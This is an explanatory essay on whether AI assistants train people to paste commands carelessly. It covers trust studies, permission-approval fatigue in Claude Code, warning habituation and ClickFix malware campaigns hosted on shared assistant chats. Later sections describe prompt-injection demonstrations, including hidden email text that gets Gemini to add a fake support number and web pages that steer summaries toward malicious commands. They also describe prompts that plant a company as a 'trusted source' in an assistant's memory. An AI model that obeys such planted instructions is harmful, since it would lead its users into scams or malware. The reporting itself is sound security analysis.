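Counting clicks on an assistant's own sources also misses most of the checking people do. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, showed them a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong, and recorded which web pages they opened. Pages the chatbot had linked to made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. When people checked, they nearly always searched for themselves.

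Whether people chose to check depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to check, in contrast to what Pyae found. However, people reported their trust after the task, so some may have reported high trust because they had just spent twenty minutes without checking any answers.

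This looks more like default trust than learned trust. People didn't visit fewer websites on the later questions, as they would have if they had become complacent during the task. But six questions gave them little time to become complacent, and the researchers gave no feedback. The students in the study by Jones and colleagues also learned nothing from the advisor's record without feedback. Checking may also have stayed high because every answer had a web search button under it and people knew that the researchers were recording their browsing.

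Yazan and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more, with a moderate correlation of 0.33. This is consistent with people learning to trust chatbots through use, but people who already trusted them may simply have used them more.

More checking might not have helped, because visiting ordinary websites had no detectable effect on whether people got the right answer. This was an unusually hard test, though, since the researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results. In the earlier formula for the value of a check, q was close to zero here, so people who never checked lost little.

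A friendly tone increased deference even when the chatbot had no track record. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave people either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that used emojis and praised their questions. People agreed more often with the warm chatbot's wrong answers. Jones and colleagues found that an AI advisor that opened with flattery was more likely to win the argument, though they hadn't varied the flattery on purpose. An assistant could therefore become more persuasive after an update that changed only its tone, and researchers following its users over time could easily mistake this for learned trust.

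Few studies follow the same people for longer than an afternoon. Of those that do, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant. It tested 67 people three times over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new ones without the chatbot.

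Over the month, the share of people's messages that expressed agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. The share that questioned it also rose, from 12.8% to 17.7%, before falling to 15.6%. More worryingly, when people made judgements alone after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

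This could mean that people had come to rely on the chatbot and had become less vigilant themselves. But the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or harder pictures could also have produced the decline. At the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. The decline therefore seems to have largely worn off between sessions, which fits tiredness at least as well as a lasting habit. Rani and colleagues had also removed the items that the chatbot misjudged before the study began. Agreeing with it more was therefore sensible, and the study didn't test whether people would have noticed if it had started to be wrong.

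### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents make decisions about commands far more often than people who occasionally repair a computer. An agent runs commands itself instead of telling the user what to type. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to stop before running commands or changing files and show a permission request, a prompt asking the user to approve the action. The user could read the command before approving it or approve it without reading.

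Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

If 97% of an agent's commands are fine, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate isn't by itself a sign of carelessness. The rise from 93% isn't evidence that users became less careful either, since the agent and its users both changed in the meantime. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting a job. They may have read plans more closely than commands, or just had preferences about how to do the work.

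To measure how often people approve commands they should refuse, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to program with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the best evidence so far that people check less as harmless requests pile up, which is the second link in the claim. But about 83% of testers who saw the dangerous command early on approved it, so repetition accounts for a fairly small part of the total failure. Either default trust or indifference could explain the high initial approval rate. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Anthropic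 doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. Anthropic was also announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests, and these results strongly supported that change.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

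Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it is what we would expect as users gain skill. A good programmer doesn't need to approve every harmless command, such as one that lists the files in a folder, and can spend that time on the risky ones.

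However, the interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user can watch an agent's work closely for programming mistakes and still overlook a command that sends a password to a stranger. Interruptions also come too late for some commands, which may already be partly finished, whereas refusing a permission request stops a command before it runs.

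The experienced users were probably also unusual. The analysis covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time it appeared had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to let it run from the beginning. Some of the increase also comes from people finding the setting. Claude Code asked for approval by default, and users who never wanted the requests may have taken a while to turn them off.

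To tell growing skill from declining care, researchers would have to measure how many dangerous commands people catch at different levels of experience. In either case, people with 750 sessions would approve commands faster than beginners, but they would catch fewer dangerous ones only if their care had declined. Anthropic's study of testers measured what people caught, but only within a single session, and its study of real users covered months of experience without measuring what they caught.

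## How ignoring one message leads to ignoring another

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as harmless requests piled up, but every request came from the same program. A thief with a web page could exploit this lapse only if it carried over beyond that program, which is the third link in the claim. Nobody seems to have tested carry-over with assistants, but researchers have tested it with pop-up boxes. In one experiment, dismissing fourteen harmless boxes nearly doubled the share of people who then clicked through a security warning.

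### How researchers measure inattention

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation to warnings with a theory from 1970, in which the brain builds a model of a warning when someone first sees it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with the model, and when one looks similar, the person relies on the model instead of looking closely. People can therefore pay little attention to a warning about a new danger if it looks like one they have seen before.

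Attention is hard to observe, and people are not very accurate when they report their own security behaviour, so researchers measure attention indirectly. *Neural Signatures of User-Centered Security* (2017) describes one method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow related to brain activity. The brain responds less to an image it has seen before. Eye trackers count fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and people make fewer of them on familiar images. Researchers also record how fast people move the mouse across a warning, since someone who moves quickly past the text is probably not reading it. These measures don't show whether people did anything unsafe, so some experiments also count how often people take the safer option.

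Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning, so habituation starts very quickly. Activity fell further with more repetitions, and EEJournal's *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015) reports a "large overall drop" after 13 repetitions. But lower activity doesn't necessarily mean people are less careful, because someone who recognises a warning may need less effort to see it and still obey it.

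An experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues cite in their review of earlier research, comes closer to showing harm. After people saw a dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, only 14% immediately noticed that its message had changed.

### A week in the scanner and three weeks on the phone

Those experiments lasted a single session, so they could not show whether people's attention returns after a rest. Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same time each day for five days. Every day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest kept changing, with a red background, an added symbol, a jiggle or a zoom.

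The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Between the first and fourth showing of a warning on the same day, the average fell by about three-quarters of a fixation. By the next day it had risen by a little over a third of a fixation, so roughly half of each day's loss remained. Recovery may also have weakened as the week went on, though the eye-tracking and brain data gave conflicting results. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the loss of fixations within a day by about a third.

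A second experiment was much more realistic than showing people security warnings 160 times a day with nothing at stake. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to visit an app store that the researchers had built but pretended not to control. Each weekday the students chose three of ten apps to install and rank. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Some were ordinary, such as setting an alarm, but about a third of the apps requested permissions such as deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The researchers told the students to reject those apps, quizzed them to make sure they knew which permissions were forbidden, and warned that they could lose their course credit if they approved too many.

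At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose permission screens always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose screens changed appearance every time still rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five of these screens a day on average, so the decline didn't require frequent warnings. A break helped here too, as the odds that a student would reject a risky app were about twice as high after a day or more away.

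Some of the decline may have come from a reasonable decision. Students who installed a risky app suffered no visible harm, and rejecting one meant finding another, so they may have concluded, like the users in Herley's account, that the warnings weren't worth the trouble. But such a decision can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, because both had the same evidence that the apps were harmless and the researchers had assigned students to them at random. The group with unchanging screens seems to have stopped looking at them. The other group's 11-point decline could have come from either cause.

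### Consent requests that look like licence agreements

Both experiments tested repeated exposure to the same kind of warning. The first strong hint that the effect spreads to other kinds of messages came from requests for consent.

Few people read the long licence agreement they usually have to accept before installing a program. They have a good reason, according to MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, because anyone who declines can't use the software. So for years, the only useful response to a long text with an Accept button was to click Accept.

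Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent request. They used response times and visits to the online help as signs of how carefully people were deciding. The more the request looked like a licence agreement, the more users blindly accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that made it clear users had a choice both made people less likely to accept, although social psychologists had found that politeness helps to get people to agree. The researchers concluded that licence agreements had presumably habituated people to accepting.

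This is an early case of legitimate software apparently training people to accept things, and the number of users is impressive. But the experiment varied only the request, not how many licence agreements people had accepted before, so the training itself is an inference. A request that looks like a contract also suggests that refusing isn't possible, so even someone who considered it carefully might accept.

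European websites have since given people far more practice at dismissing messages. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) says that more than 60% of popular European sites displayed cookie notices after new privacy rules took effect in May 2018, and that users quickly tired of them. People who dismiss several of these notices a day might well become careless about other messages, but researchers could show this only by controlling which messages people see first.

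### Fourteen harmless notifications and a warning

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested whether message boxes that had nothing to do with security could make people ignore one that did. They note that earlier researchers had seen signs of such carry-over without setting out to test it. In one laboratory study, for example, people correctly judged the risk of a browser warning on a library's website, then wrongly applied the same judgement to a warning on a bank's website. Both of those warnings, however, were of the same type.

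The researchers recruited 600 people online and paid them to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Participants had ten seconds for each picture and believed that mistakes would reduce their bonus. They also believed that each picture came from a random outside website and that they bore any risk to their computer, but they were actually looking at screenshots.

After each picture, participants saw their score in a small box and had to click a button to continue. Each participant saw a different message in place of the score once, and the experiment then ended. Half the participants got this message after the first picture, before they had seen any score boxes. The others got it after the fifteenth, when they had already clicked away 14 score boxes.

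The message was either a picture of a yellow duck or an imitation of one of four Firefox browser messages. The score box copied the style of Firefox's request for the user's location, so that request looked most like the box. A request to install a browser add-on looked fairly similar. The other two messages looked quite different. One was an offer to save a program, and the other was an offer to open a spreadsheet containing macros, which are small programs that can carry malware.

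The duck was there to rule out fatigue. If participants had simply been tired after 15 pictures, they would have hurried past the duck too, but their mouse speed and response time did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the duck at the start.

The paper reports the results as odds, meaning the number of people who clicked through divided by the number who didn't. For the location request, the odds were 0.33 at the start, which is a share of 0.33 ÷ 1.33, or about 25%. After 14 score boxes, the odds were 2.6 times as high, at about 0.86, which is a share of 46%. The same conversion gives these shares for all four messages:

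| Message | Clicked through after the first picture | Clicked through after the fifteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Share your location | 25% | 46% |
| Install an add-on | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program | 3% | 3% |

The rise for the location request is good evidence of carry-over. The researchers randomly chose who saw the score boxes first, so differences in character or past experience are unlikely to explain it. The rise for the add-on is much weaker evidence, because it only just passed a lenient statistical test and could be due to chance.

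People also answered the location request faster after the score boxes, in about 3.1 seconds instead of 4.2. Yet when the researchers later asked how much the messages had worried them, their answers followed a similar pattern whether they had seen the messages early or late. People apparently paid less attention to the request without coming to think it was less dangerous.

Vance and colleagues conclude that carry-over depends on how similar two messages look. This is plausible, but the messages also asked for different things. Someone sorting pictures has little reason to save a program, however familiar the box looks. Only about two in 60 people agreed to save it each time, so the experiment could have missed a large increase. People also responded to that message about half a second faster after the score boxes. Vance and colleagues treat this as no change, although the result was statistically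 significant by the usual standard (p = 0.021). A box that looks different may therefore offer some protection, but the experiment doesn't show that the protection is complete.

The duck also doesn't rule out other explanations besides habituation. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have become more absorbed in the game, or learned where the button was and when to press it. The task took about five minutes, and boxes appeared much faster than they do in ordinary life. Some of the effect would probably have worn off after a night's sleep.

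A journal version, *The Fog of Warnings*, appeared in MIS Quarterly in December 2025 with three experiments, two in the field and one using fMRI. Carry-over appeared in these experiments too, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to Batman pictures and a five-minute online job. It decreased when warnings looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different response. The paper also describes carry-over as unconscious, so it may happen even to people who can tell a warning from a notification when they think about it.

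In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues had earlier explained why requiring a different action to dismiss a warning might help. People remember sequences of actions as well as what things look like, and they may repeat a sequence they learned in one situation in another where it is wrong. The researchers planned to test a warning that people would dismiss by dragging a slider instead of clicking. They also suggested making people act out the danger before they could ignore a warning, for example by dragging a password to a picture of a hacker.

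### When a real request looks like fraud

Habituated people miss warning signs that are still there. A legitimate system can also make a warning sign useless, even to someone who is paying attention. Murdoch and Anderson (2010) argued in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* that banks had done this to their own customers.

Verified by Visa asked online shoppers for a password before a card payment went through. The standard advice at the time was to enter a bank password only on a secure page whose address the customer had checked. But the password form appeared inside the shop's page without its own address bar, so customers couldn't easily see who was asking. When one of the two researchers first saw the form, he worked out which website it came from and phoned his bank, which told him it was a phishing site. The site actually belonged to a contractor that ran the system for many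 British banks.

The sign-up process was worse, because banks typically let customers choose their password in the middle of a purchase, sometimes after giving only a weak proof of identity such as a date of birth. To a customer, this looked like a shop asking for personal details. One bank even asked for the customer's cash machine PIN. Criminals copied the sign-up form, and some copies also asked for PINs. Murdoch and Anderson concluded that the system, which had 250 million users through Verified by Visa alone, left customers "trained in unsafe behaviour online".

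The paper doesn't measure whether this training worked. The fake forms show that criminals thought the real one was worth copying, but Visa's name alone might have led someone who had never seen the original to trust a fake. Murdoch and Anderson have much better evidence of the loss of the warning sign. If a bank's own staff can't recognise its password form, it makes little sense to blame customers for failing to spot a copy.

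Assistants may be weakening Ohio State's rule against pasting commands in much the same way, and the incentives look similar. Shops that adopted Verified by Visa became less liable for disputed payments, and banks could pass losses on to customers, so neither had much reason to worry about what customers were learning. A company whose assistant recommends Terminal commands probably won't pay for the damage when a user later pastes a thief's command.

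### From warnings to assistants

People get into trouble with warnings by ignoring advice to stop, and with assistants by following advice to go ahead. In both cases, they act without taking in what is on the screen. The warning experiments show that this inattention can carry over between messages that look alike, but they don't show that obeying one adviser makes people more likely to obey another.

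The carry-over in the Batman experiment had little to do with trust, because the score box gave no advice for participants to trust. This helps the claim about assistants, since careless pasting could spread even if, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest, people's trust in assistants hardly grows with use. But it also narrows the claim, because if assistants make people careless only about text that looks like an assistant's answer, a stranger who phones and reads out instructions gains nothing from that carelessness.

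Pasting commands also differs from dismissing boxes because it brings a reward, so it could form a habit as well as dull people's attention. Vance and colleagues treat the two effects as separate processes in an appendix to their 2018 paper, and the warning experiments don't show how far a rewarded habit would spread. The idea that people reuse a learned sequence of actions is more relevant, since they copy, paste and press Enter in the same way whoever wrote the command.

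In the app-store experiment, the permissions changed from app to app, but the layout stayed the same for the group whose vigilance fell most. An assistant's answers also differ in content but have much the same layout, with numbered steps and a box of code. If people respond mainly to layout, new content in each answer won't keep them alert.

However, the students saw these screens every weekday. Since attention partly recovers overnight, someone who repairs a computer four times a year should start each repair with most of their caution restored. Occasional users would be most at risk late in a long repair, when they have pasted several commands that didn't work and are searching the web for another.

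Paying attention would also help less with commands than it did with permissions. The app store showed requests such as permission to delete the user's photos in plain English, but a beginner can't understand a command, however closely they look. Inattention would harm beginners more by making them miss what surrounds the command, such as an unfamiliar web address or Apple's alert about pasted commands, which people can also learn to click away.

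If carry-over works for assistants as it does for warnings, it should be stronger the more an attacker's instructions look like an assistant's. It should be strongest for a real conversation on ChatGPT's own website, as in the Huntress case, followed by a counterfeit of ChatGPT, then an ordinary web page with numbered steps and a copy button, and then an email written in paragraphs.

Impersonation predicts much the same ranking, because the pages that look most like ChatGPT also use its name. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adapting the Batman design. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive either fourteen sound answers from an assistant or none, then show everyone a bad instruction on an unfamiliar page with either the assistant's layout or its name, but not both. If carry-over is at work, the fourteen answers should make people more likely to obey the page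 with the familiar layout. If impersonation explains the obedience, people should be more likely to obey the page with the name, whether or not they received the fourteen answers.

Researchers could also test whether people obey a stranger on the phone. If people who had received fourteen good answers were more likely to obey, a familiar layout couldn't be the reason, and the result would be evidence of the general deference that the strongest version of the claim requires.

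## How attackers place instructions inside assistants' pages and answers

If the habit of careless pasting carries over most easily to text that looks like an assistant's answer, attackers would do best to publish their instructions on an assistant's own website. By December 2025 they were doing this with real ChatGPT conversations that appeared in Google search results. They had already been getting people to paste commands for well over a year, and the early versions did not involve AI.

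### ClickFix without an assistant

Microsoft first saw ClickFix between March and June 2024, and its *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) describes how the technique developed. In May 2024, a criminal group sent tens of thousands of emails about invoices and payments to organisations in the United States and Canada. The attachment looked like a Word document with an error message and a button marked "How to fix". Clicking the button secretly copied a malicious command. The victim then saw instructions for opening a command window and pasting the command into it.

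Later versions mostly replaced the error with a CAPTCHA, a test that a visitor is human. The visitor ticks a box, watches a spinning wheel and then sees instructions to open the Windows Run box, which runs a single command, and paste in a command that the page has already copied. Some of these commands contain the words "I am not a robot" and a made-up verification number, so the pasted text looks like part of the test.

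Windows Terminal warns people who paste several lines at once, and Microsoft thinks the warning may have put off enough victims to make attackers switch to the Run box. It also thinks attackers are counting on most people not knowing what the Run box is for. If so, many victims obey because the step is unfamiliar, rather than out of habit.

An older habit may still help attackers. The Center for Internet Security's *ClickFix* (2025) says the technique exploits people's familiarity with CAPTCHAs. People have completed many real CAPTCHAs, much as they have accepted many licence agreements, so their inattention could carry over to a fake one. This would be the third link in the claim, except that websites rather than assistants would have taught people the habit.

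Some attacks also defeat the checks that people learn in security courses, such as hovering over a link to see where it leads before clicking. In June 2025, attackers sent emails that appeared to come from the US Social Security Administration. Anyone who hovered over the link would have seen a Google advertising address, which redirected to a counterfeit of the agency's website. The chance that hovering would reveal the harm, q in the earlier formula, was therefore close to zero.

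### A search for disk space

The infection that Huntress investigated in December 2025 began when someone searched Google for how to clear disk space on a Mac. Nearly every step after that lacked the usual warning signs.

This person had a real problem and went looking for help, whereas much advice about fraud concerns messages that arrive uninvited. Two links near the top of the search results led to shared chats, which are conversations that users have published on the assistant's own website. One was on ChatGPT's site and the other on that of Grok, xAI's assistant. Huntress found similar results for several other wordings of the question.

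The person clicked the ChatGPT link. The page really was on chatgpt.com, so it looked right, and its address contained no misspelling and nothing that would trigger a browser warning. The page had numbered steps, a box of code, and assurances that the command would not touch personal data.

A beginner would have learned very little from reading the command. It contained the address of the attackers' server in an encoded form that looks like random characters, so even someone who knew to look for an unfamiliar web address would not have seen one. Gatekeeper doesn't inspect pasted commands, so it did not block this one.

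The script then asked for the Mac's password in plain text instead of in the usual macOS password box. This was the weakest part of the disguise, but many legitimate commands ask the same way, so a beginner would probably not have found it odd. The script silently tested the password and used it to take full control of the Mac. It installed AMOS, a program that steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. If the owner had either of two cryptocurrency apps, the script replaced it with a counterfeit that asked for the secret phrase protecting the money.

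Huntress's claim that there were no red flags is a little too strong. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a similar campaign that used a Google ad to reach people looking for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT until it produced the installation guide they wanted, then removed the earlier part of the conversation. A notice above the guide identified the page as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous user. The notice was accurate, but it was a warning only to readers who understood that the anonymous user could have dictated the answer.

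Asking ChatGPT about the malicious instructions could also have stopped the attack. When Kaspersky asked in a new conversation whether to follow them, ChatGPT answered that they weren't safe. This check was more independent than the one in the skin-disease study, because the attackers controlled the shared chat but not the new conversation. Kaspersky says ChatGPT usually handles such questions fairly well, but gives no success rate.

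### From shared chats to custom GPTs

By spring 2026, attackers were using Claude in the same way. *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, describes an operation that bought Google ads aimed mainly at people searching for AI programming tools. Trend Micro counted 106 malicious hostnames (the names of individual websites) in six waves. It says the campaign lasted seven weeks, but the dates in its report run from April 8 to June 14, which is more than nine weeks.

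In the first four waves, the ads led to imitation download pages, mostly on a free hosting service for programmers. From May 6, they led to shared chats on claude.ai. The attackers disguised some of these chats as Apple Support guides, with instructions to open Terminal and paste a command that installed MacSync, a password stealer. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the chats after Trend Micro reported them.

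Other attackers used assistants' websites to display fake outage notices. An alert from Azerbaijan's government, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), describes a page on ChatGPT's site with a notice that the web version was temporarily unavailable because of heavy traffic. The notice urged visitors to download a desktop app instead. The attackers had designed the notice and published it through a shared link.

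Huntress' *Inside FakeAgent* (2026) reports that in July 2026, attackers used a Claude artifact to imitate the official download page for Claude's desktop app. An artifact is a small web page or other item that someone makes with Claude and can publish on Claude's site. People searching Bing for the app saw a sponsored link to the fake page. The page's download button sent them to another website for a malicious program. This attack exploited trust in Claude's web address but not the habit of pasting commands, since nobody had to paste one.

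The most elaborate version, which appeared in September 2026, used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and can share. Attackers named theirs "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an official model, and bought ads to show it to people who searched Google for ChatGPT. Keverenge (2026) explains in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* that it gave essentially the same reply whatever people typed, saying that ChatGPT was having availability problems and offering a link to a "backup domain". The link led to a fake CAPTCHA with a command to paste, a trick that attackers had already been using without assistants.

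OpenAI had removed this custom GPT by September 25, but researchers found a successor two days later. Huntress says such pages often stay online for only hours or days.

Reports of these campaigns often mix up people who saw a page with people whose computers were infected:

| Campaign | Visits or page views | Known infections |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chats about disk space, December 2025 (Huntress) | – | One case described |
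| Imitation download pages and shared Claude chats, April to June 2026 (Trend Micro) | 2,530 | – |
| Claude artifact with a fake download, July 2026 (Huntress) | 7,100 | At least 29 organisations |
| Fake CAPTCHA linked from custom GPTs, September 2026 (Huntress) | – | At least 40 incidents, two of them traced to a custom GPT |

Trend Micro refers to more than 2,000 victims, but the 2,530 figure is the total number of visits across its six waves. Trend Micro doesn't say how many visitors ran the command. Dividing Huntress's 29 organisations by the 7,100 page views doesn't give the July attack's success rate either, because Huntress sees infections only among the organisations it protects, one organisation may have several infected computers, and page views can include repeat visits.

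*Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) reports at least 40 infections related to the campaign. According to a Huntress statement quoted in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026), all 40 incidents involved the fake CAPTCHA page, but Huntress had confirmed only two as coming through a custom GPT. The other 38 victims may also have used one, or they may have reached the page without seeing ChatGPT.

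### When the assistant gives the bad instruction

In the shared chats, a criminal used an assistant to write a page for other people to find. An assistant can also pass on a bad instruction in a user's own conversation, where they see no notice about an anonymous author and no advertisement to distrust.

One method is prompt injection, which is text hidden in a page or file that an assistant reads and treats as instructions. In July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, published a demonstration using Google's Gemini. The attacker sends an email containing white text on a white background. The recipient can't see this text and asks Gemini for a summary. Gemini reads the hidden text and adds a warning that the recipient's password is at risk, with a phone number that a fake support agent could answer. Google said at the time that it had seen no evidence of anyone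 using the method in a real attack.

A month later, the security company CloudSEK combined this idea with ClickFix. It hid many copies of the same instructions in a web page, so that they would outweigh the visible text when an assistant summarised the page. The summary could then include steps for running a malicious command. This too was a demonstration, with no known victims.

By 2026, ordinary businesses were using a milder version. In February, Microsoft's security researchers described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in two months. The companies only wanted recommendations, but a thief could use the same kind of button to make an assistant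 recommend a malicious website weeks later.

Assistants can also give bad instructions without any attacker's help. The security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 well-known brands and published the results in July 2025. The answers included 97 domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. An attacker could register an unclaimed domain and wait for assistants to send people there.

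These models are old, so the error rate may be quite different today. Searching the web doesn't necessarily prevent these errors, though. Netcraft also found that Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web for its answers, had recommended a fake Wells Fargo login page above the bank's real one. This mistake is particularly unfortunate because the user may be trying to be careful. Trend Micro advises people to go directly to official websites instead of clicking on ads, and asking an assistant for the official address could seem like a sensible way to do that.

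Programmers face a similar problem with packages, ready-made software that they install by name. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 language models write 576,000 pieces of code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented package ten times each, 43% of the invented names came up every time. Attackers can exploit this repetition by finding out which names a model tends to invent, registering them and publishing malware under them.

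The researcher Bar Lanyado had already tested whether anyone would install such a package by registering an empty one under a name that models kept inventing. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of them probably came from automatic systems or from people copying other people's instructions, since the name also appeared in a project published by the Chinese company Alibaba. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered another invented name after finding it in instructions for AI agents in more than 200 software projects. With agents, an invented name can pass from one model's output into another's instructions without a person deciding to trust it.

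These routes would provide the clearest evidence that attackers can exploit trust in assistants' advice, because the user is talking to the real assistant and the attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone. But most examples of these routes are demonstrations and tests. Most of the confirmed infections come from fake downloads and fake CAPTCHAs, where impersonation is a good explanation.

### How common the attacks are

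ClickFix was already very common before attackers started using shared chats. Android Headlines' *Microsoft warns rising ClickFix attacks are fooling users into running malware* reports that it accounted for 47% of the initial access incidents (those in which an attacker first gets into a system) that Microsoft's Defender Experts team recorded over a year. That figure appeared in 2025. In December of that year, Huntress said it had never before seen AMOS spread through instructions formatted like an assistant's answer. So lures on assistants' websites can't explain most of ClickFix's early growth.

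A more recent figure is lower. According to SecurityBrief UK, ClickFix made up 14.9% of initial access activity in the incidents one analysis examined between March and May 2026. The two figures come from different sets of incidents, and the companies may have classified them differently, so the gap doesn't show that the technique declined by two-thirds. Microsoft (2026) still names ClickFix-style deception among the methods attackers use to exploit people, but its summary gives no new percentage.

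Neither percentage measures how many of the attacks involved an assistant's name or website. Sultan (2026), in *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms*, reports an analysis of 1,258 submissions to ANY.RUN, a service that runs suspicious files and links in a sealed-off environment. The submissions were connected with fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides. This is decent evidence that such lures are now common, but some people may have submitted a file because they were suspicious of it, not because it had fooled them, and several people may have submitted the same file.

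Counting every case that mentions AI would exaggerate the problem. For *Fake AI, real malware*, the security company Sophos kept 38 cases that involved attackers using AI or abusing AI products, and excluded another 52. Harmless AI programming tools had set off an alarm in 25 of the excluded cases, and an AI-related word had appeared only incidentally in the other 27.

### What attackers gain from an assistant's name

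Attackers clearly think assistants' names and websites are worth using. They pay for ads that lead to pages on these sites, and they soon replace pages that companies take down. But this is weaker evidence of users' trust than it seems.

The attackers Trend Micro followed gave up their imitation pages and moved entirely to shared chats on claude.ai, perhaps because people trusted the real address more. But they may have cared mainly about evading security software, which, as Trend Micro points out, has no suspicious address to block when a page is on claude.ai. Their traffic fell after the move, from about 68 visits a day in the first four waves to about 19 in the last two. That doesn't show that the shared chats were less convincing, because visits depend mostly on the ads and not on what people did when they arrived.

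Other attackers don't use a real assistant page. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that spread AMOS and MacSync through a large group of look-alike websites. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) includes an otherwise ordinary phishing email that imitated ChatGPT and led to a button for updating payment details. The person behind the fake Claude app in July had apparently done much the same thing in April with Docker, a popular tool for programmers that isn't an assistant.

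Most of the 2026 campaigns also targeted people who wanted to get an assistant rather than its advice. In Trend Micro's data, 82.8% of visits came from lures about AI programming tools, while the rest of the campaign imitated help with Mac storage and maintenance. Someone who searches for a Claude download and lands on claude.ai has good reason to think they are in the right place, even if they have never used Claude. The disk-space chats fit the claim about habit much better, because their victims were following an assistant's advice about a routine problem.

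Assistants may still have made the download lures more believable. Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware* quotes researchers at the security company Push Security, who say that AI tools have "normalized command-line installation workflows" for inexperienced people. This is close to the argument about Ohio State's rule. Zorz tells readers that no legitimate website will ask them to paste something into Terminal, but Trend Micro recommends installing programming tools with package managers, which people normally operate by typing or pasting commands. Huntress has a narrower rule, that no legitimate website asks people to paste a command to prove they are human. That rule still works, but it wouldn't have helped the person with the full disk.

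The companies also disagree about who falls for these attacks. Trend Micro thinks the attackers wanted technically skilled people who are used to running commands. Push Security describes people who can't tell a good command from a bad one. Kaspersky thinks the targets are curious about AI but have little experience with it. If Kaspersky is right, months of good help from an assistant can't be the main reason victims obeyed. None of the three companies supports its description with data about victims.

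### What victims' records could show

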